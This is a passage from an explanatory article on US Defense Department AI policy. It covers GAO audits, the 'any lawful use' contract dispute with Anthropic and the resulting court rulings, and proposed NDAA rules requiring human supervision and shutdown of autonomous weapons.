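That second review, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), found that the department wasn't systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases, because its policies didn't require officials to. The department keeps adding suppliers to GenAI.mil, so if one contracting team finds that a clause on data rights is too weak, another may still sign the same clause a year later. The department agreed to change its policies.

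It also agreed to both recommendations in the October audit, to give the council a charter and to deal with the division's need for staff. GAO lists both as open, with no completion date. The charter should be easy, but the staffing may be harder, judging by how the department has handled an older GAO recommendation to set a timeline for defining its AI workforce. The department partly agreed to that one, promised to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 and said it would need more money to finish. By September 2025 it had given GAO no further information. GAO has now suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on the AI workforce and collaboration.

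### "Any lawful use"

AI companies usually sell their models with a usage policy, a list of things customers may not do. Hegseth's strategy gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into its contracts for AI services. Under that wording, a company can't forbid uses that the law allows.

For example, a supplier's ordinary policy might ban help with designing weapons, which a customer that designs weapons can't accept. Holland & Knight warned contractors that the new term would conflict with common commercial safety limits and suggested some companies might need a separate product for the military.

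Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security work, but it still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute over those two limits then moved quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth meets Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gives the company three days to accept "all lawful uses" |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
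| 3 March | Hegseth formally finds that Claude is a "significant supply chain risk" |
| 6 March | The department's chief information officer orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 3 June | Hegseth declines to reconsider |
| 27 August | A federal court in California sets aside one of two designations |
| 25 September | The appeals court in Washington, D.C. upholds the other, by two votes to one |
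| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Michael wrote the memorandum that supplied most of the department's reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the court's opinion. He argued that Anthropic could change Claude's guardrails and its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael concluded the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding.

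The underlying question is who should set limits on the military. Hegseth told senators that Anthropic's chief executive "shouldn't have sole decision-making over what we do", the Washington Examiner reported. He has a point, since voters can remove a government but not the head of a software company, and a commander needs to know before an operation whether a tool will work.

Amodei argued in February that current models weren't reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI can do. On this view, "lawful" is too weak a limit. An agency might legally buy location records, browsing histories and purchase data on millions of people, and AI would let it combine them into profiles that no human staff could compile. The department can also rewrite its main rule on autonomous weapons, because that rule is its own directive.

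Both sides could have been right about this and stopped working together. The department was free to buy from someone else, as it did in May. The designation went further by barring Claude from the systems contractors use for the department's work. According to the Examiner, the government had historically reserved this designation for foreign companies.

### What the courts decided

The two rulings are compatible because they concern different laws. The California court set aside a designation made under a procurement statute that defines supply-chain risk narrowly. The appeals court considered a broader 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. It said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law.

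The majority held that a company needn't have a bad motive to pose such a risk. Anthropic had said it had no back door or remote "kill switch", but the judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't rely on AI that is never updated. They also rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim, finding that the department had acted because the company refused a contract term, not because it campaigned for AI regulation.

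Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was aimed at deliberate subversion. The law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", and she did not believe Congress meant it to cover a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Her warning is credible because Google and OpenAI also retrain their models, so the majority's reasoning about new versions could apply to them too. The main difference was that Anthropic said no. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

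The designation under the 2018 law remains in place while the court considers the petition. Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The losing side could still appeal to the Supreme Court after that.

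A deal would be quicker. Amodei met senior officials at the White House on 17 April, and Trump said afterwards that an agreement was still "possible". The two sides were evidently no closer by October, when Anthropic was still in court. The department has several other suppliers, which gives it less reason to compromise.

### What Congress could change

So far Congress has mostly asked questions about the department's use of AI, as when it commissioned GAO's audit. The defence bill for fiscal year 2027 could go much further. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared two versions in mid-October, one passed by the full House and the other by the Senate Armed Services Committee. The bill was still pending in Congress in early December.

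The Senate committee's version would write much of Directive 3000.09 into law and add detail to it. The military would have to:

- let human operators supervise these systems, and step in or shut them down
- build in fail-safes that return control to a person
- keep records of the data and logic behind the choice of targets
- record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in a central repository
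- never use AI to make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon

None of this would ban autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association notes that the committee largely endorsed them and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Much of the text came from Democrats, including Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot, and the Republican majority accepted it. Kelly then voted against the whole bill, citing its $1.15 trillion cost and a lack of transparency.

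Putting the rules into law would matter because officials can change a directive without asking Congress. Trump has already ordered a new version, and the department's Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that don't come from a statute. A law would also narrow what "any lawful use" permits. If it required autonomous weapons to have a means of being shut down, a weapon without one would be unlawful regardless of the contract's terms.

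The repository might be just as useful, because the department's staff could learn from a record of near misses, though the public might not see any of it.

The committee's text is weaker on surveillance, Anthropic's other concern, and less specific than other Democratic proposals. It would allow AI to help choose targets for nuclear weapons, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid. It has little to do with the office work for which GenAI.mil is mostly used. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published on 22 October, the Center for American Progress urged lawmakers to put strong safeguards in the final bill.

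### Is slow approval the bigger danger?

Like Hegseth, the Senate Appropriations Committee thinks the department adopts technology too slowly. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists "the lagging pace of acquisitions and procurement of innovative technologies" among the weaknesses that military operations exposed in 2026. The committee controls money that the department wants, so it has less reason than Hegseth to praise his programme.

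Delay can also make office work less safe. Some troops were already doing paperwork on public chatbots, and an approved one with a few known faults was probably safer.

Slow approval can even hold back oversight. A Marine Corps official told GAO that Responsible AI tools weren't available in the classified environment, where many of the riskiest systems run. Whatever the cause, getting those tools onto classified networks faster would make the department more careful.

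The opposing argument is that use has grown enormously while the means of checking it have not. One good test of a chatbot can protect everyone who uses it, so oversight doesn't need to grow as fast as use. But the department's site now has chatbots from three companies that keep replacing their models, and somebody has to repeat the test for each new one.

The two sides have less reason to disagree about office tools than they suggest. Giving the working council a charter wouldn't delay anything. Filling the Responsible AI Division's seven empty posts might speed things up, because the division is responsible for removing policy barriers as well as for testing. The three organisations that didn't know whether anyone would monitor their systems could find out without postponing a launch.

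Weapons are harder because a realistic test takes time and a failure can kill people. The Senate committee wants the department's independent testing office to make sure autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions, against an enemy that adapts. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.
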